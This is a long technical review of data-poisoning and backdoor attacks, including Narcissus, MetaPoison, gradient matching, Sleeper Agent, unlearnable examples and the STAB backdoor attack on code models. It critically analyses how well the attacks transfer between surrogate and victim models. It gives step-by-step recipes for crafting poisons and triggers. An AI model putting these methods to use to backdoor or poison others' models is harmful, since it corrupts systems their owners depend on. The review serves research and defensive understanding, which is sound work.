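On Tiny-ImageNet, Narcissus succeeded 85.81% of the time after altering 0.05% of the data, compared with 1.72% for the best earlier clean-label attack that works on inputs from any class. The victim models' accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than half a percentage point on all three data sets.

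The earlier attacks used far fewer poisons here than in most of the literature, where attackers usually alter 5% to 20% of the data. On CIFAR-10, Label-Consistent and two simpler clean-label attacks exceeded 90% success when they poisoned 70% of the attack class. However, accuracy on that class dropped from 94% to around 85%, which a careful victim might notice. The table is good evidence that Narcissus needs fewer poisons, but not that the other attacks fail however many poisons they use.

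Narcissus also transferred well between architectures. Zeng and colleagues tried all nine pairings of ResNet-18, GoogLeNet and EfficientNet-B0 as surrogate and victim on CIFAR-10, and the attack succeeded 82% to 100% of the time. GoogLeNet, which had resisted the polytope attacks under whole-network fine-tuning, misclassified at least 99.5% of triggered images.

Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues (2025), in *Wicked Oddities*, tested Narcissus independently and got less consistent results. It succeeded 56.2% of the time on CIFAR-10 with 25 randomly chosen base images, but 90.4% of the time on Tiny-ImageNet. The attack class may explain part of the gap on CIFAR-10, since Zeng and colleagues attacked the bird class, while Nguyen and colleagues used the airplane class in their main experiments.

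### Why the attacker can know so little

A clean-label backdoor with an arbitrary trigger, such as a small checkerboard, works only if the victim network learns that the checkerboard means "Peter". The poisons are genuine photographs of Peter, so the network can already label them correctly from his face, and training does little to teach it the new association. Narcissus starts with a pattern that already raises Peter's score, so training only has to strengthen the effect.

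Suppose a network scores a photograph of Maria 5 points higher for "Maria" than for "Peter". Before training on the poisons, a checkerboard trigger doesn't change this gap, while a trigger made of Peter's features reduces it by 1.2 points. If the training adds 0.8 points to the effect of each trigger, they reduce the gap by 0.8 and 2 points. In a linear network, multiplying the triggers by three raises these reductions to 2.4 and 6 points. Only the trigger made of Peter's features then changes the answer, because its effect is larger than the 5-point gap.

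This trigger also requires less knowledge than a targeted attack on one photograph, such as the polytope attacks, which depend on where the victim's network puts Maria's photograph in feature space. In a backdoor attack, the victim trains on the same pattern that the attacker later adds to the input, so the network adapts to the trigger. Computing one δ over many photographs of Peter also averages out the peculiarities of individual images.

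Zeng and colleagues argue that the direction into a class depends mostly on the images of that class, which the attacker has, and much less on its boundaries with other classes. They didn't test this directly, but their experiments with I-BAU give it some support. I-BAU is a defence that repeatedly reconstructs a possible trigger and trains the network to ignore it. It began to reconstruct patterns that visibly resembled the training images, and the network's ordinary accuracy suffered, while the Narcissus trigger still worked. The trigger therefore seems about as hard to remove as the genuine features of the class. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' account, in which networks learn predictive patterns that people can't see.

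Narcissus, however, requires the attacker to alter the input at test time. It can make the company's system identify a doctored photograph of Maria as Peter, but the system still identifies an untouched photograph of her as Maria. The magnified trigger can change each pixel by up to 48 out of 255, or 19% of the range. Zeng and colleagues consider this acceptable because people inspect test inputs less closely than training data.

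A perturbation this large might fool a network that has never seen a poison, which would make the attack evasion rather than poisoning. Zeng and colleagues list a success rate of 0.44% for a clean CIFAR-10 model, but ordinary mistakes would produce about that rate, so they may have measured it without the trigger. Results from Nguyen and colleagues are more informative. When they put the Narcissus trigger on easy-to-classify images, it succeeded only 13.1% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 1.9% on Tiny-ImageNet. With hard images, the rates rose to 89.7% and 95.8%. If the trigger worked mainly by evasion, the choice of base images would have made little difference.

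The trigger can also make the poisons detectable because it contains a lot of fine, rapidly changing detail. A detector for such detail caught all the triggered images. Zeng and colleagues then restricted the trigger to smoother patterns, which reduced the detection rate to 59%. The smoother version succeeded 90.3% of the time on CIFAR-10, but with poisons making up 0.8% of the data, 16 times the usual share.

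To fool a door camera, the attacker would need a trigger that still works when photographed. Zeng and colleagues optimised a patch of 8 by 8 pixels under random positions, rotations and changes of hue, and used it to poison 50 Tiny-ImageNet images. When they showed the patch to a camera on a phone screen, the model's prediction changed to the attack class. White and random patches failed in the same test. They demonstrated this on video but gave no success rate over repeated trials.

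### How different can the public data be?

Zeng and colleagues used only one public data set for each victim, so they didn't measure how success falls as the public data becomes less similar to the victim's. All three pairs were fairly similar. Both data sets in the face experiment show faces, and the other two pairs consist of everyday objects and animals. The classes have different names, but some are closely related, such as bullfrogs in Tiny-ImageNet and frogs in CIFAR-10.

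One of their ablations shows how much the surrogate needs the attack class. On CIFAR-10, they skipped the fine-tuning, so the surrogate learned only from Tiny-ImageNet. The attack still succeeded 70.6% of the time after 150 trigger updates and 85.9% after 1,000. With 1,000 updates, five rounds of fine-tuning raised the success rate to 97.4%, but 15 rounds gave only 83.8%, perhaps because the surrogate had overfitted the attack-class images and left little loss for the trigger to reduce. Even without fine-tuning, the attacker used images of the attack class to compute the trigger.

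Nguyen and colleagues tested public data that was less similar to the victim's. Their attacker also supplies a single class, but adds a standard trigger and uses the surrogate only to choose which images to poison. The surrogate learns to distinguish the attack class from public images, and the attacker poisons the photographs on which the surrogate's loss is highest. The face in such a photograph predicts the name poorly, so the victim model is more likely to learn the trigger.

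The surrogates were trained on Tiny-ImageNet, while the victims classified either CIFAR-10 or GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. The table shows success rates on ResNet-18 victims when the attacker poisoned 10% of the attack class. The surrogate treated all the public images as one class.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, random images | CIFAR-10, chosen images | Traffic signs, random images | Traffic signs, chosen images |
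|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 45.0% | 80.8% | 5.8% | 6.2% |
| Faint cartoon overlay | 37.6% | 57.3% | 41.5% | 50.1% |
| Wave pattern | 60.5% | 79.1% | 48.1% | 51.7% |

Choosing images with the surrogate added 19 to 36 percentage points on CIFAR-10 but less than 9 on traffic signs. This suggests that a surrogate trained on dissimilar public data is less useful, but the experiment can't separate the effect of that dissimilarity from two other differences. The traffic-sign attack class had only 1,500 images, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, so the attacker had fewer poisons, and the victim had 43 classes instead of 10.

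A surrogate trained on Tiny-ImageNet was also of limited use against face classifiers. With the wave trigger on 20% of one person's photographs in PubFig, using this surrogate to choose the images raised the attack's success rate from 13.2% to 16.3%. Using a downloaded network that had learned general image features without labels raised it to 24.9%. More variety in the public data didn't reliably help either, and in most of the comparisons on CIFAR-10, images chosen using surrogates trained with 200 public classes were less effective than those chosen using surrogates trained with ten.

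These results may understate the difficulty for Narcissus. Its surrogate must respond to individual pixels in much the same way as the victim to compute a trigger, while a surrogate that ranks photographs of Peter from typical to unusual needs only a rough representation of his appearance.

### Flat minima and code models

Code models can suggest names for functions or write short descriptions of them. Developers train these models on public code, and an attacker can publish poisoned code without knowing which other repositories the victim will collect. *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents STAB, an attack designed for this situation.

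STAB's trigger is new names for the variables and other identifiers in a piece of code. The program still runs as before, but a poisoned model responds to the new names with an output the attacker chose. In the naming task, for instance, the model suggests "load_data" whatever the function does. The attacker has to publish the altered code with this false output, so the attack isn't clean-label. Poisons made up 5% of the training data, a hundred times the share in the CIFAR-10 test of Narcissus.

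A fixed trigger, such as the same useless line in every program, works across data sets, but the defence KillBadCode detected almost all such triggers. Adaptive attacks are harder to detect because they use different names for each program. According to Chang and colleagues, the best earlier adaptive attack, AFRAIDOOR, transfers poorly because the weaknesses it finds are specific to one data set.

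Their remedy concerns how the attacker trains the surrogate. Training normally looks for parameters θ that give a low loss L, regardless of how quickly the loss rises nearby. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for parameters whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|v\|\le\rho}\ L(\theta+v)$$

Each update first moves the parameters a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there, returns to the original parameters, and uses that gradient for an ordinary training step. This steers the surrogate towards flat minima, where small changes in the parameters barely affect the loss.

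For example, if the loss is zero at two minima with curvatures of 100 and 1, moving one parameter by 0.1 raises the loss to ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 at the sharp minimum and to 0.005 at the flat one. Chang and colleagues hypothesize that a surrogate at a flat minimum has learned general patterns in code, and that triggers computed on it therefore depend less on the surrogate's own data.

The attacker must then choose the new names, but gradient steps don't work directly on a choice between whole words. STAB gives each identifier a set of probabilities over possible names and feeds the surrogate a mixture of the names, weighted by those probabilities. It adjusts the probabilities by gradient steps so that the surrogate produces the output the attacker wants, with penalties that keep each identifier's name consistent and different identifiers distinct. Finally, it draws one actual name for each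 identifier.

Chang and colleagues tested all nine combinations of surrogate and victim data from three collections of Python code (Py150, CodeSearchNet and PyTorrent). They attacked two pretrained models, PLBART and CodeT5, on both tasks. They report that STAB had an average success rate of 80.1% across data sets, 12.4% above AFRAIDOOR.

Their detailed results give different averages. Over the 24 results in which the surrogate and victim used different collections, STAB's mean success rate is 85.0% and AFRAIDOOR's is 77.5%, a lead of 7.5 percentage points. When both used the same collection, the means are 85.9% and 85.2%. Changing the source lowered STAB's mean by about 1 point and AFRAIDOOR's by about 8. Each collection appears equally often on both sides of this comparison, so differences in how easy the victims are to attack don't distort it.

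The loss of 8 points is small compared with the fall in the frog test, even though the frog surrogates were trained on data from the victim's own source. But these attackers could poison more data, write false outputs and alter the test input. All three collections contain Python, so the results don't show what would happen if the surrogate's data were in a different programming language.

The ablations give the flat-minimum hypothesis only partial support. Replacing sharpness-aware training with ordinary training lowered attack success on PLBART by 1.6 to 5.5 points, an average of 3.6. STAB's average lead over AFRAIDOOR on that model was 5.3 points, so sharpness-aware training seems to account for about two thirds of it. However, Chang and colleagues averaged the ablation results over all surrogates, including those trained on the victim's own collection. If flat minima help by making triggers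 less specific to one data set, most of the drop should occur when the surrogate's collection differs from the victim's, and the published averages can't show whether it does.

They also cite the wider spread of results under ordinary training as evidence that sharpness-aware training finds more stable triggers. They describe this spread as variation across combinations of data sets, but the listed spreads don't fit that description. For code summaries on Py150, STAB's listed spread is 0.31 points, but the three surrogates gave 80.7%, 79.4% and 78.9%.

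Chang and colleagues didn't measure how flat the surrogates' minima were, so sharpness-aware training may have helped in some other way. For example, it may have changed the variety of triggers, which they mention when explaining why a large ρ makes the attack less successful. The simplest version of the argument, in which the victim's parameters lie close to the surrogate's, can't apply here because the surrogate was a small network with two encoder and two decoder layers, and its parameters had no direct counterparts in PLBART or CodeT5.

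### Evasion without shared classes

Narcissus requires images of the attack class. An attacker who has none, and whose surrogate lacks that class, can aim for a similar class instead. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) tested this approach for evasion in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*.

They grouped ImageNet classes into 30 broader ones, such as birds and big cats, and gave 15 to the surrogates and the other 15 to the victims. Their attack has three steps:

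1. Send the victim ordinary images of the surrogate's classes and record the label it gives to each. The victim has no lizard class, for example, but may call many lizards snakes.
2. For the class that the victim should wrongly predict, choose the surrogate class that the victim most often mistakes for it. To get "snake", the attacker aims for "lizard".
3. Compute a perturbation that makes the surrogates' internal features resemble those of the chosen class.

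The perturbation limit was 16 out of 255, and the attack used two surrogates together. The table shows some of the success rates, averaged over six victim architectures. In the first split, the surrogates and the victims each had some kinds of dogs, cats and vehicles. In the second, the surrogates had all the dogs and the victims had all the cats.

| Split | Class the victim should predict | Surrogate class the attacker used | Success |
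|---|---|---|---|
| First | Either of two dog groups | Spaniels | 69.2% |
| First | Snake | Lizard | 56.5% |
| First | Beetle | Spider | 5.7% |
| First | Large vehicle | Boat | 2.1% |
| Second | Large vehicle | Train | 44.8% |
| Second | House cat | Spaniels | 22.5% |
| Second | Fungus | Fruit | 5.6% |

Mean success over all tested pairs was about 33% in the first split and 21% in the second, where the two sets of classes had less in common. The victims confused boats with large vehicles, but perturbations based on boats almost never worked, so a strong match between classes is not enough to predict success. Matching internal features worked far better than raising the surrogate's score for the chosen class, which averaged at most 13.8% success for any pair in these splits.

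The first step requires querying the victim, but only with unaltered images and only for the predicted label. Inkawhich and colleagues describe the number of queries as small, but in an experiment with a model that recognises places, they sent all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. They note that the matches are often obvious enough to guess and hardly change with the victim's architecture, so an attacker might instead query a different model with the same classes.

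Further queries during the attack help much more. For one pair in the second split, where the attacker used monkeys to get a prediction of weasels and their relatives, success rose from 24% with no queries to 61% with 500 per image and 81% with 1,000. With the same numbers of queries but no surrogate, success was 12% and 30%.

A poisoner could use such queries only if the company retrains its system regularly. Peter could then query the current version to learn which strangers it mistakes for a given customer. These evasion experiments don't test whether poisons based on such look-alikes would work after retraining.

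### Same classes from different sources

The attacker may also know the victim's classes but collect the images elsewhere. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) studied this case for evasion attacks in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*. DUMB refers to the dataset source, the model architecture and the balance between classes. The surrogate and victim can match or differ in each, which gives eight cases.

The team collected images through Bing and Google for three tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. Each data set had 10,000 images. They trained 72 models with three architectures and four class balances, then tested seven optimised attacks between the models.

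A difference in architecture reduced transfer the most. Attacks generally transferred better between models with the same architecture, even if one had learned from Bing and the other from Google, while attacks across architectures were often almost unsuccessful. Class balance also mattered. When the victim had trained on four times as many women as men, attacks that disguised men as women worked regardless of the surrogate's balance, but disguising women as men was very difficult.

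The study provides less evidence about how much a different source reduces the attacker's success. Alecci and colleagues compared attacks from Bing to Google with attacks from Google to Bing. Both directions involve a mismatch, so a difference between them shows that the choice of source matters, but not how much success the attacker would gain by using the victim's own source. The two data sets may also overlap. The team removed duplicates within each one but mentions no check for pictures that both search engines returned.

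Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, applied the same scheme to models that detect manipulated faces. Their strongest attack succeeded 99.6% of the time when the attacker had the victim's model and 65.1% in the case they call cross-dataset. All their surrogates and victims were trained on FaceForensics++, and only the test images came from elsewhere, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of training the surrogate on data from another source.

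## Do poisons transfer when the victim trains from scratch?

Narcissus succeeded against victims trained from scratch, but its attacker also alters the image at test time. It is harder to make such a victim misidentify an unaltered photograph of Maria, because the victim starts from random parameters and learns its feature extractor from data that already contains the poisons.

Feature collision and the polytope attacks work by moving the last layer's boundary. When a victim fine-tunes its whole network, training can change the features instead, and a victim that trains from scratch has even more freedom to do so. Each poison is a picture of Peter with a faint perturbation, so the new extractor can place it among his other photographs without moving the boundary past Maria's.

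*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) tested feature collision on victims trained from scratch, using altered dog images to make the victims classify birds as dogs. The attack never succeeded, regardless of the number of poisons. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) reports higher success rates against a smaller network. Bullseye Polytope's objective succeeded 3.75% of the time against a ResNet-18 and 78.75% against a network with only six layers, while feature collision succeeded 1.25% and 52.5% of the time. This is possibly because the small network's features vary less between training runs. The six-layer test also allowed larger changes to each pixel, up to 32 instead of 16, which may account for some of the difference.

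### Simulating two training steps

MetaPoison goes back to the two-level problem, but simulates only two steps of the victim's training:

$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\alpha\nabla_\theta L(\theta_0,\delta),\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\alpha\nabla_\theta L(\theta_1,\delta),\qquad \delta\leftarrow\delta-\eta\,\nabla_\delta\,\ell(x_t,y_a;\theta_2)$$

L is the training loss on the clean images and poisons together, α is the size of a training step, and η is the size of a change to the perturbations δ. The last gradient is backpropagated through both training steps, so it measures how changing a pixel in a poison would alter the loss on Maria's photograph, labelled Peter, two steps later.

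Poisons fitted to one surrogate at one moment of its training failed on new networks. The full attack therefore uses 24 surrogates at different stages:

1. Train the surrogates for different numbers of epochs (passes through the training data), so that some have barely started and others are well advanced.
2. Simulate two training steps on each surrogate with the poisons in the data, and compute the loss on the target image.
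3. Average the 24 losses, change the poisons' pixels to lower the average, and clip the changes to the permitted range.
4. Train every surrogate for one more epoch on clean data. Restart any that has reached the last epoch from new random parameters.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the poisons have had 60 updates.

Huang and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 8 out of 255, plus a slight colour shift. They used ten target images for each pair of classes and trained six victims on each set of poisons. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attacks succeeded 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the classes and the architecture.

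The poisons also transferred between three quite different architectures. Those made on a ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on the other two, but those made on a VGG13 did much worse on the ResNet20. Huang and colleagues suggest that VGG13's poisons were less general because it lacks batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside a network.

MetaPoison also makes possible some attacks that feature collision can't achieve. For example, Peter might alter photographs of himself so that the system later fails to recognise him. In a test of this kind of attack, victims misclassified the target bird in every trial and the target airplane in 95%. But the attacker had poisoned every training image of the target's class, which is 10% of CIFAR-10.

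The drawback is that this takes a lot of computation. Making 500 poisons for CIFAR-10 took about six hours on one graphics processor (GPU). Geiping and colleagues estimated that the work was equivalent to nearly 9,000 epochs of ordinary training, and that poisoning ImageNet the same way would take more than 500 GPU-days.

### Matching the target's gradient

Geiping and colleagues replaced the simulation with a simpler aim. A clean-label attacker can't add Maria's photograph under the name Peter, but can alter photographs of Peter so that they push the parameters in nearly the direction that the mislabelled photograph would. The attack is called gradient matching:

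$$\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\ 1-\cos\Big(\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_t,y_a;\hat\theta),\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i;\hat\theta)\Big)$$

The first gradient comes from Maria's photograph with the label "Peter", and the second from the poisons with their correct label. Both are computed at the surrogate's parameters θ̂. The objective is 0 when the two gradients point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. It compares gradients from different images in one network, whereas Demontis and colleagues compared the gradients of different networks.

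The cosine ignores the gradients' lengths, which change too much during training for any set of poisons to match throughout. But Geiping and colleagues found that minimising the squared distance between the gradients worked better for small, thin networks. Both objectives match gradients for the parameters of every layer, while feature collision matches only the features that reach the last layer.

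The attack has four steps:

1. Take a network already trained on clean data, and choose n images of the attack class as base images.
2. Give each one a random perturbation within the pixel limit.
3. Compute the two gradients, change the poisons' pixels to bring the gradients closer in direction, and clip the result. Do this 250 times.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 from eight random starts, and keep the set of poisons with the lowest objective.

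The calculation uses the target image, the poisons and the surrogate's parameters, but none of the clean images. That makes it fast enough to poison ImageNet in under four GPU-hours. Geiping and colleagues point out that it also means the attacker doesn't need precise knowledge of the full training set. However, the surrogate must still be trained on some data, and MetaPoison's simulated steps use the clean images directly.

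### Why the victim drifts towards the error

A numerical example shows how 1% of the data can determine the direction of a training step. Suppose the network has two parameters, and the gradient for Maria's photograph labelled Peter is (1, 0). A training step then lowers the loss for that wrong answer if the first entry of the training gradient is positive. The clean images have an average gradient of (−0.02, 0.05), so training on them alone would raise the loss. If the poisons have an average gradient of (4, 1), the training gradient becomes

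$$0.99\times(-0.02,\ 0.05)+0.01\times(4,\ 1)\approx(0.02,\ 0.06)$$

and the step lowers it. The poisons outweigh 99 times as many clean images because the clean gradients are small on average, as they are once a network fits most of its data.

Geiping and colleagues give a general condition. Let A(θ) be the loss on the target image with the attack class as its label, and L(θ) the victim's training loss, poisons included. The victim trains by plain gradient descent with step sizes α_k, and γ_k is the angle between the gradients of A and L at step k. The proof assumes that A is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most M for each unit of distance the parameters move. After one training step,

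$$A(\theta_{k+1})\le A(\theta_k)-\alpha_k\,\|\nabla A\|\,\|\nabla L\|\cos\gamma_k+\alpha_k^2M\,\|\nabla L\|^2$$

The middle term is the progress made by moving in a helpful direction, and the last term is an allowance for curvature. Progress exceeds the allowance when

$$\alpha_kM<\cos\gamma_k\,\frac{\|\nabla A\|}{\|\nabla L\|}$$

So if the angle is below 90 degrees and the step is small enough, the victim lowers the attacker's loss while trying only to lower its own. (The paper's main text prints the ratio of gradient lengths upside down, but the proof in its appendix has it this way round.)

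The proposition also concludes that if the angle stays clearly below 90 degrees from some step onwards, the gradient of A shrinks to zero, so training ends at a stationary point of the attacker's loss. This doesn't follow from the stated conditions. Suppose there is a single parameter θ, with L = θ²/2 and A = log(1 + e^θ), and training starts at θ = 1 with a step size of 0.5. Each step halves θ. The two gradients always point the same way, and A falls at every step, from 1.31 towards 0.69. But the gradient of A approaches 0.5, because training converges to the minimum of L. The conclusion also requires the steps to stay long enough relative to the gradient of A. In practice, well-aligned poisons can push the model in the right direction throughout training and still leave Maria's photograph correctly classified.

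The condition on the angle is also hard to meet. It must hold for the gradient of the whole training set at every set of parameters the victim passes through, while the attacker aligns only the poisons' gradient, at one set of parameters. Real victims also train on small random batches, with momentum from earlier steps.

There is some evidence that the alignment carries over anyway. Geiping and colleagues tracked the angle between the gradients while training one clean and one poisoned ResNet-18. The gradients were positively aligned in both networks early in training, but the alignment later turned negative in the clean network and stayed positive in the poisoned one.

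They also note that with no pixel limit, the best poison is the target image itself, whose gradient matches whatever the model's parameters are. A larger limit lets the poisons come closer to that image, so they should depend less on the particular surrogate.

### Crops and flips

Most image classifiers train on randomly shifted, cropped and flipped copies of their images, and this augmentation can disrupt a finely tuned perturbation. Gradient matching succeeded in every trial when the victim trained without augmentation, but only 32.5% of the time when the victim used it. In both cases, the attack used one surrogate, poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and changed pixel values by at most 16.

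The remedy is to apply random shifts, crops and flips to the poisons before computing their gradient in step 3. The software calculates how each original pixel affects the transformed image, so the optimiser can still improve the original. These transformations raised the success rate to 91.25%. Geiping and colleagues found them about as useful as an ensemble of eight surrogates, with no extra computation. Under similar conditions, MetaPoison succeeded 42.5% of the time on a ResNet-18.

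These rates come from ten target images with eight victims each, so they depend heavily on which ten the team drew. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* ran gradient matching on 100 airplane images with all nine possible attack classes, training eight victims for each combination. The success rate averaged 78.94%, but 59% of the combinations succeeded every time and 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time. This attacker knew the architecture and the entire clean training set.

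### From one architecture to another

Geiping and colleagues tested transfer between architectures on CIFAR-10 with the stricter pixel limit of 8, using 500 poisons among 50,000 images and 100 trials per victim. The table shows how often each set of surrogates succeeded.

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNetV2 victim | VGG11 victim | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% | 29.7% |
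| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% | 33.0% |
| Two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% | 40.7% |

Poisons made on one ResNet-18 worked nearly as well on MobileNetV2 as on another ResNet-18, but they seldom worked on VGG11. Adding three more ResNet-18 surrogates didn't help against VGG11, while adding two VGG11s and two MobileNetV2s raised the success rate from 8% to 35%. An attacker who can't identify the victim's architecture can therefore use surrogates of each likely architecture, though this requires training more of them. The smaller differences in the table mean little, since a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points with 100 trials.

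In their main ImageNet experiments, Geiping and colleagues made poisons on a public pretrained network with the same architecture as the victim, then trained the victim from a new random start. These experiments therefore did not test transfer between architectures. With 0.05% of the images poisoned and no pixel value changed by more than 8, the attack succeeded against ResNet-18 in eight of ten trials, each with a different target image and one victim. It also worked on other architectures, including MobileNetV2 and ResNet50, each with its own matching surrogate. They tested transfer to an unknown architecture by using ResNet-18 poisons against a commercial training service, with weaker results.

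### Sleeper Agent

*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) adapted gradient matching to backdoors. The trigger is a small colourful patch, and the attacker wants the victim's model to classify any photograph of Maria that carries the patch as Peter. The attacker aligns the poisons' gradient with the average gradient of many photographs of Maria that carry the patch and the label "Peter". The patch itself never appears in the training data.

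This goal is broader than changing the prediction for one image, and Souri and colleagues added two techniques to reach it. They choose the images with the largest gradients as base images, since these influence training most. They also retrain the surrogate on the poisoned data every 50 updates, because a surrogate trained only on clean images poorly approximates a victim that will train on the poisons. On CIFAR-10, with ResNet-18s as both surrogate and victim, the attack succeeded on 34% of patched images with neither technique, 59% with retraining alone, 63% with image selection alone, and 85% with both.

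That last rate required 500 poisons and a pixel limit of 16. It fell to 37% with a limit of 8, and to 25% with 50 poisons. This helps explain why Sleeper Agent reached only 6% in the comparison with Narcissus, which gave it 25 poisons.

Souri and colleagues then varied the architecture, using ensembles without retraining.

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNetV2 victim | VGG11 victim | Average in the paper |
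|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four, victim's architecture left out | 63.11% | 42.40% | 55.28% | 53.60% |
| Six, victim's architecture included | 68.46% | 67.28% | 85.37% | 73.30% |

(The three rates in the second row actually average 73.7%.) The gap of about 20 points overstates the value of including the victim's architecture in the ensemble, because the second ensemble also has two more networks. In a separate test using only ResNet-18s, going from two surrogates to four raised the success rate from 65% to 75%. The gap between the two ensembles also varied by victim, from 5 points for ResNet-18 to 30 for VGG11.

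### The common benchmark

The benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues also compares six attacks on victims trained from scratch. For CIFAR-10, the attacker used a ResNet-18 as the surrogate and could change pixel values in 500 images by up to 8 out of 255. The victims were a ResNet-18, a MobileNetV2 and a VGG11. Gradient matching succeeded 26% of the time on average across the three victims, and no other attack exceeded 2.7%. Geiping and colleagues report a higher average for gradient matching, 29.7%. The difference comes entirely from MobileNetV2, where the success rate was 25% in the benchmark and 36% in their results.

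The order changed on TinyImageNet, where the victim was a VGG16 and the attacker could alter 250 of the 100,000 images. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44% of trials, gradient matching in 32%, and feature collision in 4%. The other three attacks never succeeded. Each attack had only 25 trials, so the top two had 11 and 8 successes, which is too close to establish which attack is better.

The difference between Bullseye Polytope's 44% on TinyImageNet and its 2.3% on CIFAR-10 is too large to be chance. One possible reason is that the poisons made up a larger share of their class. Each attack draws its base images from a single class, and a TinyImageNet class has only 500 training images, so the attacker altered half of the class, compared with a tenth on CIFAR-10. If half the images in one class share features with another class, it may be harder to learn features that separate the two. Few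 outsiders could poison so much of a class. When Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class, the largest single source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results.

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues also keep an online leaderboard for the benchmark, which lists no attack newer than gradient matching.

### Whose data did the surrogates learn from?

All these tests train the victim from a new random initialization, and many also use an architecture the attacker hasn't seen, but few use training data the attacker hasn't seen.

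| Test | Surrogate's training data | What differed in the victim |
|---|---|---|
| MetaPoison, CIFAR-10 | The victim's own data set | Random start, and in some tests training settings or architecture |
| Gradient matching, CIFAR-10 | The victim's own data set | Random start, and in some tests architecture |
| Gradient matching, ImageNet | The victim's own data set, through a downloaded network | Random start |
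| Sleeper Agent, CIFAR-10 | The victim's own data set | Random start, and in some tests architecture |
| Common benchmark, from scratch | Not clearly stated | Random start, and architecture for two of the three CIFAR-10 victims |

Souri and colleagues' algorithm starts by training the surrogate on the victim's training data and uses that data again in each retraining, although they call their tests with an unseen architecture "black-box". In the benchmark, the surrogate for gradient matching must at least have had the victim's classes among its outputs, because the attack needs a score for the attack class.

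*Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses a surrogate to choose which wrong class each group of triggered images should receive. The paper reports high transferability because changing the surrogate's architecture and optimiser altered the success rate by less than 3.3 points. As in earlier work, the surrogates were trained on the original data set.

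A search of the original papers and of work from 2025 and 2026 found no test of MetaPoison, gradient matching or Sleeper Agent in which the victim trained from scratch and the surrogate's data shared no examples with the victim's. Narcissus provides the closest evidence because its surrogate was trained mostly on public images. However, its attack relied on a trigger in the test image, so its success doesn't show what would happen with an unaltered photograph of Maria.

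Gradient matching may keep some of its effect, since its poisons already have to work at parameters far from the surrogate's. The victim starts at random parameters and passes through many others during training. If the surrogate and victim learn the same predictive patterns from different photographs, the poisons' gradient may stay aligned with the target's in both. But the victim's clean images determine the path its parameters take and the gradients the poisons have to overcome. In the frog test, disjoint data reduced success even though the extractor was frozen.

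A fairly small experiment could measure how much less often poisons succeed when the attacker lacks the victim's training data. A team could split CIFAR-10 in two and train all the victims on one half plus the poisons. It would make some of the poisons on surrogates trained on that same half and the rest on surrogates trained on the other half. Both groups would use the same base images, architectures and number of training images, and every network would start from a new random initialization. The base images would have to come from outside both halves, or one group of surrogates would already have learned from the clean versions of the poisons.

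## Can poisons be made without a surrogate?

Every attack on Maria's photograph so far has needed a surrogate. An attacker who only wants to lower a deep network's overall accuracy doesn't need one, so not having seen the victim's training data hardly matters. However, the attacker has to alter nearly all the training images in every class they want to damage.

Demontis and colleagues needed far fewer poisons against simple classifiers. Researchers have mostly studied such attacks on deep networks as a way to protect data. For example, a photographer might add faint noise to pictures before publishing them, so that anyone who scrapes and trains on them gets a useless network. Here the photographer is the attacker and the scraper is the victim. The altered pictures are usually called "unlearnable examples".

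### Noise made with a surrogate

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, introduced error-minimising noise:

$$\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \min_{\hat\theta}\ \sum_{i}\ell(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i;\hat\theta)$$

The perturbations δ and the surrogate's parameters θ̂ are both optimized to lower the same loss. The algorithm trains the surrogate for a few steps on the altered images, changes the pixels to lower the loss further, and repeats until the surrogate makes almost no errors. An image whose loss is already near zero produces almost no gradient, so the victim learns little from its content. The noise can be specific to each image or shared by a whole class. The surrogate was usually trained on the victim's entire training set for image-specific noise and on a fifth of it for class-wise noise.

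Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, did the opposite. They trained a surrogate on the clean version of the victim's training set, froze it, and computed ordinary evasion perturbations with one of two objectives:

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \sum_i \ell(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i;\hat\theta)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \sum_i \ell(x_i+\delta_i,\,g(y_i);\hat\theta)$$

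The first objective pushes each image out of its class. The second pushes it into an assigned wrong class g(y), such as "cat" for every dog. The images keep their correct labels. If such perturbations carry real predictive features, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, the victim learns to associate cat features with the label "dog" and then mistakes clean images of cats for dogs. The victims did confuse the same pairs of classes, which explains why their accuracy fell below the 10% expected from guessing. On the full ImageNet collection, the second objective cut accuracy from 66.6% to 1.5%, while the first cut it only to 36.6%.

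Huang, Ma and colleagues found that image-specific adversarial noise did not stop a network from learning, but later work got a different result. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) attributes the difference to the number of gradient steps, which was 20 in the earlier work and 250 in the later. The type of surrogate also matters. When Fowl and colleagues used an adversarially trained surrogate, the victim still reached 82% accuracy.

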